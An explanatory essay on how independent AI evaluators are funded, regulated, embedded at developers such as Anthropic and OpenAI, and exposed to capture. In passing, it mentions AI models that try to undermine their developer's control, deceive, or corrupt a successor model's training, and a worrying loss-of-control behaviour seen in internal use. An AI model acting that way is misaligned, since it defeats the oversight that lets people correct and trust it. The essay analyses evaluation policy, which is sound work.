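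Deployers may also take an evaluator's advice and get the work done elsewhere. In *Experts vs. Discounters*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2007) consider experts who have to put effort into a diagnosis while competing with discounters that can't make one. Customers can learn what they need from the expert and buy it from the discounter, so the expert has a reason to withhold advice. Similarly, an AI evaluator might spend weeks working out which failures matter for a hospital's chatbot, and the hospital might then run the recommended tests with free software. The evaluator could lose the testing fees that paid for its diagnosis, even though the software can't replace its judgement.

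The argument from independence is therefore most convincing for a buyer who would bear a large loss, can't check the developer's work, and can recognise a competent outsider. An insurer that covers a hospital's chatbot meets the first two conditions. It would pay claims if the chatbot gave dangerous advice, so it has good reason to give less weight to a test run by the company that sold the model.

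### What buyers spend

The market for checking AI systems is already sizeable. AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts over 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which employs an estimated 12,500 people. It puts the companies' value added in 2024 at about £1.01 billion, or roughly £1.9 million per company.

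These numbers are weak evidence of demand for independent tests of frontier models. Developers and deployers can do assurance themselves, and third-party firms make up a fairly small part of the British market. Assurance also covers every kind of AI and includes work such as checking a company's data and algorithms for bias. The same few outside evaluators appear repeatedly in frontier developers' system cards, so frontier safety probably accounts for very little of the £1.01 billion. The government has set aside £11 million for new ways to assure high-capability systems, about 1% of the market's value added.

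British buyers also have trouble telling good assurance from bad. The UK government found that the quality of services was unclear and that none of the existing certifications were issued by an organisation accredited by the national accreditation body. It cited a World Privacy Forum estimate that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. A buyer who can't identify a competent assessor may reasonably decide that the developer's free test is good enough.

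Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* concludes that demand for independent assurance is well below its value. The Partnership, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, identifies regulation, liability and market expectations as the main sources of demand. It expects demand to grow as buyers learn more about AI risks and as assessors improve. It also hopes that developers will give assessors better access if customers ask for assured products, though it thinks governments may have to intervene directly.

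Insurers might become important customers, but the Partnership expects this to take time. Insurers cannot price many AI risks until assurance improves, and assessors need insurers and other customers to pay for that improvement. Insurance would also mainly cover legal liability, which leaves out harms nobody can successfully sue over.

Deployers can also run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes large organisations building their own checks, mostly from scratch, because they lack shared standards and independent verification. Fathom campaigns for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems, so it has an interest in emphasising this lack. But a bank's own testers are also independent of the developer, so a deployer can value independence highly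 and still never hire an outside evaluator.

### Findings that benefit everyone

Even if no developer undercuts them, evaluators have trouble charging for a published warning that helps everyone. Economists call such a warning a public good because one person can use it without leaving less for others, and the evaluator can't easily exclude people who haven't paid.

Suppose a $60,000 evaluation would save each of 100 deployers $10,000. Together they would save $1 million, but no single deployer would save enough to justify buying the evaluation, and each would prefer that the others pay. The evaluator could instead keep the report confidential and sell 100 copies at $600 each, which would cover its costs. But then the public would get no warning, and the evaluator would have to prevent customers from sharing the findings.

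Public support doesn't solve this problem by itself. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans favored mandatory independent safety standards for developers, even if AI progressed more slowly. Respondents could support the standards without paying anything, and few of them could commission an evaluation.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, set out the public-good problem mathematically for benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI models. They treat a score as a combination of the AI model's true quality and two kinds of error:

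score = quality + bias + noise / *B*

*B* is the benchmark's validity, or how well it distinguishes between the best AI models. If the noise term has a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical random error is 5 points when validity is 2. If validity falls to 0.5, the error grows to 20 points, enough to hide a real difference of 10 points between two models. Bias, such as a score inflated by training on the test questions, remains even when random error is small.

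Test questions become less valid over time. A question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best AI models, and it becomes useless for comparing them once they can all answer it. Questions also lose value when they appear in training data. Esposito and Zhang represent this by multiplying a question's value by (1 − *z*), where *z* is 0 for a question that developers and their models have never seen and 1 for one that is fully exposed. They cite SuperGLUE, a set of language tests on which AI models passed human performance within 18 months.

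As models improve, only the hardest questions remain useful, and few experts can write them. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty. Benchmark producers therefore have to spend more just to keep a test equally informative. METR faces this problem now that its task suite is no longer hard enough for the best models.

The producer underinvests because it receives only a share, *α*, of the benefit its spending creates. Society gains most if the producer keeps spending until another dollar yields only a dollar of total benefit. But the producer stops when another dollar would return only a dollar to itself, and at that point the total benefit from that dollar would still be 1/*α* dollars. For example, a producer that captures 20% of the benefit stops when another dollar would still create $5 of value.

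The conclusion follows whenever *α* is less than one, so what matters is how much less, and that can't be derived mathematically. Esposito and Zhang have pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a platform for expert AI work. The data can help show that expert judgement is expensive, but they don't measure how much of a benchmark's value its producer captures.

Developers that create tests also capture only part of the benefit, but their share may be larger than an independent evaluator's because they can use the results to improve their own models and decide when to release them. If so, developers would do more of the testing even if they never offered customers a free test, and evaluators' independence alone would not make up the difference.

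Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping current questions secret while publishing the procedures for writing and scoring them. They also recommend independent governance and lasting public or quasi-public funding. Secrecy slows the loss of validity, but the producer's income still has to come from taxpayers, donors or customers whom the law requires to pay.

### Customers created by law

A law can prevent free-riding by requiring every developer to pay for an outside assessment. Such a law would also make the price of a developer's own test irrelevant, since even a free one would not meet the requirement. The measures that governments have adopted or proposed differ in whether they require outside assessment.

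Illinois has the clearest requirement, SB 315, which makes large frontier developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). California's and New York's existing laws on frontier developers contain no such requirement (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

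The developer chooses the auditor. Kalkar and colleagues report that the law requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies but names no authority to approve them. While the bill was in committee, one legislator complained that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbor from becoming an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Lawmakers then clarified who could be an auditor, in amendments that drew on requests from Anthropic and others. TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards.

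A compliance audit is also a different product from a model test. An auditor can confirm that a developer followed its published safety rules even if those rules are weak, and may not need to run any new tests. The Illinois law could therefore create more work for audit firms than for organisations that specialise in finding dangerous capabilities.

California has concentrated on making evaluators easier to recognise. SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate IVOs that demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods". A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register by 2029. As Kalkar and colleagues point out, SB 813 doesn't require any developer or deployer to hire an IVO. Designation might still increase demand by helping customers identify competent evaluators, which they must be able to do for independence to be worth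 paying for.

Connecticut gives companies a reason to buy independent assessments. Under HB 5222, the state can approve up to five IVOs for a pilot programme in which companies may have their AI systems assessed. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a verified company can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. That gives an outside assessment a legal value that the developer's own test lacks. Demand will depend on how likely companies are to be sued and how much weight courts give the verification.

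The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to having independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks. The developers choose the evaluators. Exceptions include models that are at least as safe as one already assessed and cases in which the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Because of the second exception, the commitment would weaken if evaluators went out of business.

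Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each voluntarily committed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, under the White House Accord they signed with President Trump in September. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The companies' commitments with set dates do not limit what auditors may charge or what else they may sell to the companies they audit.

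The federal FRONTIER bill would go furthest towards creating a regular market. The version introduced in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets different requirements for two groups of developers, based on revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending would have to hire a third party to audit each year whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time.

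For annual audits, the July version bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payments that depend on the result. It sets no minimum or maximum audit fee. Its definitions don't explain whether a consulting contract would count as a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a firm could audit a developer while selling it other services. For IVOs, the Commerce Department would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding disclosure.

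The bill would also require the government to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risk. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Like the liability condition in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, this rule would punish an expert for doing too little. It might also encourage IVOs to recommend more precautions than necessary, since the developer would pay for them.

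*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a revised FRONTIER bill still relies on IVOs but contains no binding federal safety standards. The bill would leave stronger state laws in place. A competing proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, so taxpayers would pay for some of the testing that developers would otherwise buy. Congress has passed neither bill, and sponsors will have to reintroduce either one if it doesn't become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

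| Measure | Does anyone have to buy? | Who picks the assessor? | Limits on price or other business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, large developers, every year from 2028 | The developer | Auditor must be financially independent |
| California SB 813 | No | The customer, who may choose a state-designated IVO | IVO must show independence |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register by 2029 | The customer | Registration only; no known price limit |
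| Connecticut HB 5222 | No, but verification can help in court | The state approves up to five IVOs | No known price limit |
| EU Code of Practice | Only developers that sign, with exceptions | The developer | Evaluator must be independent; no set price |
| White House Accord | Six companies have promised to | The developer | None in the dated commitments |
| FRONTIER bill, July version | Yes, if it becomes law | The developer, from licensed IVOs for the largest companies | No mutual financial interest or results-based pay for audits; IVO rules still to come |

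Of these governments, only Illinois has a law in place that forces developers to buy audits. The law keeps a developer's free test from undercutting auditors, but auditors can still undercut one another. A developer that wants only to satisfy the law has little reason to pay for more than the cheapest acceptable audit, and a large consultancy could bid low in the hope of winning more profitable work later. Without a minimum fee or a standard for how thorough an audit must be, careful evaluators could lose contracts to less careful ones.

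Evaluators would also have few customers, because only a few companies build frontier models. If an evaluator with $4 million in annual fixed costs won three of the six companies in the White House Accord as clients, each would have to pay about $1.3 million a year towards those costs. If one left for another auditor, the other two would have to pay $2 million each.

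## The case that evaluators will survive but depend on developers

An evaluator with only three clients can hardly afford to lose one, and its clients know it. It may stay in business for years and still avoid findings that would upset them. People who hold this view expect evaluators to grow on terms that developers set, rather than be priced out of the market.

Rising budgets and new contracts for evaluators are therefore evidence against undercutting but not against dependence. Testing for dependence requires checking who controls an evaluator's money, access and publications, and whether the evaluator still publishes findings that the developers it evaluates dislike.

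### The Accenture agreement

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture, one of the world's largest consultancies, would evaluate its models from inside the company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red teaming, safeguard tests, and alignment assessments (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends). Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) adds together the $1 billion or more that each company expects to invest over five years. Both investments are for building the capacity to do this kind of work and are not fees.

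Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, and Anthropic itself raised the main objections to this agreement. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, when announcing the agreement, Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet. It also acknowledged that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

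Anthropic gave two main reasons for going ahead. The first was that evaluators inside the company can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and question employees directly. The second was that Accenture knows how customers use models in practice, because it helps businesses and governments in many industries use AI. Anthropic added that the evaluators would make its accountability easier to verify and would not reduce it.

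An earlier deal shows Accenture's commercial reasons. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture's programmers would get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Anthropic called its largest deployment ever. The companies also planned to sell jointly to banks, hospitals and governments. These clients want to know whether a model is safe, so a reputation for evaluating models would probably help Accenture win their business. Accenture could also sell its evaluation skills to other AI developers.

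Accenture doesn't need the evaluation work to survive. Anthropic's planned investment averages $200 million a year, which is less than 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. By this measure, Accenture is safer from financial pressure than a small testing firm that gets half its income from one developer.

Accenture's conflict of interest comes from the rest of its Claude business. Suppose it earned $500 million a year from helping clients use Claude, and a damaging evaluation eliminated a tenth of that work. Accenture would lose $50 million even if Anthropic welcomed the criticism and paid the evaluators in full. Pooled funding would remove Anthropic's control over the fee but wouldn't prevent this loss. Accenture could reduce the loss by moving clients to another developer's model, although staff trained on Claude would then be less useful.

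### METR's access at Anthropic

In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff what it called employee-like access and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators, including Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

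These terms were a clear improvement for METR. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic block the review entirely. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But the review relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR had little chance to find anything the company had left out.

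METR had far more to work with for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much Anthropic's research had sped up. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

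Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern about research data. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It had also kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

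Readers of the assessment therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether the missing evidence supports the conclusion. They have to trust METR, which found that much of this evidence could support more than one interpretation. Readers have to rely more on the evaluator's independence when a developer redacts more.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee level" access in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the newsletter writer Mowshowitz considers all four good choices but agrees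 that their access falls short of what Altman promised.

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, has published detailed terms for its work with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' written reasoning in full. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends, after screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

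Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing. Transluce controls the content of its report, subject to redactions of non-public information, and can disclose if the redactions significantly affected its conclusions. But it can't publish any results about internal-only models. That is a serious limit if Apollo Research is right that some of the worst risks may arise inside a developer long before a model's release, for example if a model tried to corrupt its successor's training.

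Transluce could report to part of OpenAI's own governing structure, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. Because the committee is independent of OpenAI's managers, a manager couldn't simply suppress a serious finding. Outsiders would still have to rely on the committee to act.

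Apollo Research has more time. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine their developer's control over them. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request them just because a finding is unfavorable. To publish information from conversations with employees, Apollo needs either formal confirmation from OpenAI or independent proof, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

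METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misbehavior during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and a company can benefit from such work without getting an independent opinion.

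| Evaluator and host | Who pays | Control over publication | Planned length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | More limited rights than METR's | Investment over five years |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic gives free tokens | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | Ongoing |
| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Two assessments intended |
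| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models | Six weeks |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Unclear | Redactions, but not because a finding is unfavorable | Four months |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication | Unclear |

Developers also have power over whether an arrangement continues. Both companies host these evaluators voluntarily, so either can decline to renew. Transluce listed no rule on who could end its pilot early, but the pilot's short length gives OpenAI plenty of influence anyway. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce may be finishing its first report while it negotiates access for the second.

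In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) rejects Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, because they work for the government, but Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, and METR's staff know this. SE Gyges also notes that METR had only about 35 employees, too few to keep track of a company that employs thousands.

### When a developer invests in an evaluator

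A developer can also gain influence over an evaluator by owning part of it. Anthropic took part in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. OpenAI later considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information cited by Mowshowitz.

A company in which Anthropic has invested is therefore examining the inside of OpenAI's models. The investment gives OpenAI a reason to be careful about what Goodfire sees, though it gives Goodfire no obvious reason to be lenient. The conflict would be more direct if Goodfire assessed Anthropic. Under Anthropic's rule, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. A complete rule would also cover developers' equity in evaluators.

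A minority investor usually has much less control than an owner. But the founders of a testing firm may still not want to offend a company that could one day offer billions to buy it. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence that founders can resist this temptation.

### Free tokens and the value of access

METR refuses developers' money, which removes the most direct way for a developer to reward a favorable report. But it accepts free tokens, and SE Gyges objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell and says METR's are worth millions of dollars. SE Gyges suspects METR of being less independent than its refusal of cash implies, not of reselling the tokens.

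Free tokens probably cost the developer much less than they are worth to METR. For example, tokens with a list price of $3 million might cost the developer $1 million to supply. If the developer withdrew them, it would save $1 million, but the evaluator would have to find $3 million or do less testing.

Access can be worth even more than tokens, because donors support an evaluator partly for its ability to see things others can't. Suppose a nonprofit raises $20 million a year and its donors would withdraw $8 million if it lost access to one developer. If publishing a harsh report carried a 10% chance of losing that access, the expected cost would be $800,000. A commercial evaluator that earned $8 million in fees from the same developer and ran the same risk would face the same expected cost.

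Refusing fees therefore protects an evaluator only to the extent that its donors would keep supporting it after a dispute with a developer. They might well do so, and some might even give more to an organisation that a developer had cut off for being honest. A commercial evaluator would have no such supporters if a developer stopped paying it. METR's policy of refusing fees gives it an advantage, but losing access would still matter to it.

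An evaluator can avoid this pressure by working only with public models, as many of the academics who test for bias do, but it then gives up most of what it could learn about training and internal use. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because the problems arose much earlier in development. So the evaluators who are freest to criticise a developer may know too little to make the most important criticisms.

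### Donors whose wealth comes from AI

Evaluators that refuse developers' money need other funding, and much of the available philanthropy comes from people who invested in AI companies. SE Gyges describes the main donors to Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, as investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the organisation from which METR split off.

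SE Gyges accepts that METR has mostly ended this financial tie. But METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. SE Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds the same pattern across the field. He mapped the connections between AI companies, their investors, charities and the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that fund evaluators. Bak-Coleman doubts that readers would trust evaluators of BP and Shell if the evaluators' money came from oil investors through a charity.

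The comparison is uncomfortable, but a donor's Anthropic shares would influence an evaluator only if the donor cared more about their value than about the safety work, and the evaluator knew this and softened its findings as a result. No donor is known to have asked for a softer finding. Many of these donors also support evaluators because they think AI is dangerous, and few oil investors would fund climate research out of a similar concern about oil.

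Bak-Coleman anticipates the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. The donors can no longer get rich from those shares, but the shares' value still determines how much the charities can give. With so few funders in the sector, a safety scandal that cut a developer's value could also shrink the budgets of the evaluators who exposed it.

These donors may influence which evaluators exist more than what any evaluator finds. A funder who worries most about AI escaping human control will support people who test for that. Those people can be honest in every report and still leave other dangers for others to test.

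### Friends and former colleagues

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", in a passage SE Gyges quotes. It also works from a shared research centre that hosts staff from some developers. SE Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic, and suggests that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly.

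Bak-Coleman gives examples of people moving between these organisations. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. METR and Transluce are two of the four organisations OpenAI has chosen, and this senior-level connection makes agreement between them slightly weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected evaluators.

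Some of this is hard to avoid, because few people know how to examine a frontier model and many of them learned by working for a developer. A rule that excluded everyone with a former colleague at Anthropic or OpenAI would exclude many of the people with the relevant skills. Waiting periods are more practical, and OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors include them, along with disclosure of conflicts of interest.

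Under METR's policy, staff are asked to write down every potential conflict of interest and then imagine publishing the list. If a reasonable outsider who read it would have "materially less trust in the assessment", there is a problem. Bak-Coleman quotes this test with approval and asks whether the whole field would pass it. METR can take one employee off a project because of a close friendship, but that solution doesn't work for ties that most of the organisation shares, such as a workplace or a funder.

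### What METR has published about Anthropic

These ties do not seem to have made METR timid in reviewing Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. It criticised an employee survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully.

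METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this partly on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model, and said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. An evaluator without its own results could not have accepted the conclusion while finding Anthropic's evidence for it insufficient.

METR was critical again in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold in the company's own safety rules.

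These reviews are good evidence against the claim that METR approves whatever Anthropic writes. They don't show how METR would behave with more at stake, because both times it accepted the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic's business. The risk may have been low, in which case a fully independent evaluator would have agreed too. METR would face a much harder test if it concluded that Anthropic should withdraw a profitable model, which has not happened.

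Five months after the critical review in May, Anthropic gave METR more access and gave up its veto. A company that wanted only flattering evaluators would have looked for a different one. But Anthropic had just promised the public and the White House that it would accept outside scrutiny, so dropping its best-known critic then would have been embarrassing. It might be more willing to do so once public attention fades.

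### How choosing evaluators could lead to capture

Economists call an assessor captured when it serves the company it is supposed to check. An appendix to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* uses a simulation to explore how AI evaluators could be captured, with mixed results. A simulation can show that capture is possible under certain assumptions, but not how common it is, because the researchers choose how the simulated developers and evaluators behave.

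A hypothetical example shows both the danger and this limitation. A developer works with ten evaluators, five strict and five lenient. Each year it drops one in five of the strict ones, keeps all the lenient ones, and replaces each evaluator it drops with a newcomer that is equally likely to be strict or lenient. The number of strict evaluators then falls by an average of 10% a year, from five to about three after five years and to fewer than two after ten.

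In the example, all ten places are always full, no evaluator changes its opinion or takes a bribe, and a reader would find nothing wrong with any single report. If the developer dropped strict and lenient evaluators equally often, the average would stay at five of each. The size of the shift therefore depends on how much more often the developer drops strict ones, which has to be measured at real companies. Embedded assessment is only a few months old, so there have been hardly any renewals to count.

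The example also shows why an evaluator's personal honesty doesn't fully answer the critics. Even if METR's staff are as professional as SE Gyges says, the developer can still decide how many organisations like METR it works with and how much of the work goes to others.

### Minimum conditions

Evaluators have some power of their own if they act together. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR and Transluce, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for access, transparency and independence in outside evaluations. Transluce will use AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI, so that readers can judge how far those conditions limited its findings.

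The Forum followed this in November with an open letter on the conditions under which embedded evaluators should work. The letter demands, among other things, that frontier developers rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman responds that evaluators can't establish their independence by declaring it, and that the Forum's members have the kind of ties that would make an outsider doubt them. He has a point, but a published standard at least gives outsiders something specific to check.

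A shared minimum could also improve the evaluators' bargaining position. If a developer forbids one evaluator to mention redactions, the evaluator may give in for fear that a competitor will take the job. If all 12 Forum members refuse, the developer has to improve the terms or look outside the Forum. It may find a replacement quite easily, because the Forum can't bind non-members, and a large consultancy with other business to protect may not mind leaving redactions unmentioned.

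## The case for leaving most testing with developers

The terms developers offer outside evaluators matter less if developers can do most of the testing better themselves. Developers know how they built the model, can test it during training, and can start fixing a fault the day they find it. On this view, cheap in-house testing is mostly good for safety, and a developer that had to pay an outsider for every test would probably run fewer.

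### One organisation, two jobs

Economies of scope exist when one organisation can do two jobs for less than two organisations would spend on one each. Suppose a developer spends $6 million a year looking for faults while it trains its models, and a separate organisation would spend $4 million testing the finished models. Each budget includes $2.5 million for the same secure computers, testing software and engineers who understand the models. A developer that does both jobs pays for these only once, so it spends $7.5 million instead of $10 million. Testing the finished models therefore adds $1.5 million to its costs, while an outsider would have to charge $4 million.

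In this example, hiring the outsider costs $2.5 million more, which the developer could instead spend on more tests. The actual difference would be larger if the developer's staff had to set up the outsider's access and answer its questions, and smaller if the outsider worked inside the company and used the developer's computers and tools.

Developers can also reuse their tests, but this gives them an advantage over outsiders only when each company's models need their own tests or when outsiders can't get access to several companies. If a set of tests costs $2 million to write and $100,000 to run, a developer that uses it on five models pays $500,000 per model. An outsider that uses it on five models from each of four developers pays only $200,000 per model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents at four developers in a single exercise.

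### Faults that appear early

Many of a model's problems arise before release. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, covers checks on the model's training tasks and data, which outsiders have rarely been able to see. Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour review before its staff could use the model widely as an agent. The most worrying behavior appeared only after that review, in internal use that Anthropic was monitoring, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A short outside test would probably have missed it too, because long tasks on a network are hard to reproduce in a few days.

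Apollo Research sees faults that arise early in development as a reason to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Early testing requires access, which developers have but can share. The need for early testing is a reason to leave the work to developers only if sharing that access is too expensive or too risky.

### When developers want outsiders

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, argues that outside assessment should complement internal testing, not replace it, because "internal teams possess deep knowledge of their systems and development processes".

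The Forum describes three uses for outsiders. They can confirm the developer's work by checking whether it ran its tests properly and drew sound conclusions. They can assess robustness by choosing their own methods and seeing whether the developer's safety claims still hold. They can also supplement the developer's skills or staff, as when a biosecurity specialist helps design a test. Limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while a model close to one might also need testing by other methods.

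Repeating a developer's tests is expensive. An outside evaluator may need a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and even then the model may not give the same answers twice. The Forum therefore expects outside evaluators to focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

This is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but the developer decides when to bring in outsiders and how much to ask of them. A developer that underestimated its model would also underestimate how much outside testing the model needed.

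### Who should write which tests

The Oxford memo *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* proposes choosing who writes a test by criteria that don't start from the developer's interests. The first step is to find out who can write the test, which depends on expertise, money, and access to the model and any classified information. The second is to choose among them by speed, efficiency and independence, and by whether a government could tell if the test didn't work.

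AI companies do well on expertise, access and cost but badly on independence, which matters less when others can verify the test. The memo applies these criteria to three examples.

| What the test would measure | What the test's author needs | Who should write it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons | Extensive model access and possibly classified information | Government institutes |
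| Whether a model helps people use unclassified information to make biological weapons | Rare expertise but little model access | Outsiders with public funding, and possibly companies |
| Whether a model can help with cyberattacks, tested without access to its inner workings | Cybersecurity skills but little model access | Outsiders with public funding, and possibly companies |

The memo doesn't leave any of the three to companies alone. In the last two, governments might require companies to write tests as well, provided others could verify those tests.

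These criteria concern who writes a test, but a different organisation could run it. A developer could run a government's test on its own computers and keep much of the saving from economies of scope. The memo also suggests that governments could require developers to register their internal tests in advance, which would make it harder to drop a test that went badly.

### Business opposition to mandatory audits

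American business groups argued for self-assessment in comments to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which summarises them in *Required Evaluations* (2024). The Business Roundtable wanted the government to let industry assess itself, and the Developers Alliance wanted accountability measures to be voluntary. TechNet thought requiring independent audits was premature. An association of human-resources executives objected that auditors had no accepted standards for measuring bias and that audits could violate intellectual property rights. The US Chamber of Commerce estimated that an audit would cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars".

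NTIA replied that governments could keep costs down, for example by letting auditors ask specific questions instead of collecting all the underlying data. Among developers, Anthropic recommended mandatory red teaming for the most general models, while OpenAI thought voluntary commitments should be enough for testing before release.

The cost objection has since become much weaker for the largest developers. A $500,000 audit would be 0.25% of the $200 million a year that Anthropic plans to invest in evaluation capacity. Illinois has made audits compulsory from 2028, and six large companies have promised to hire auditors.

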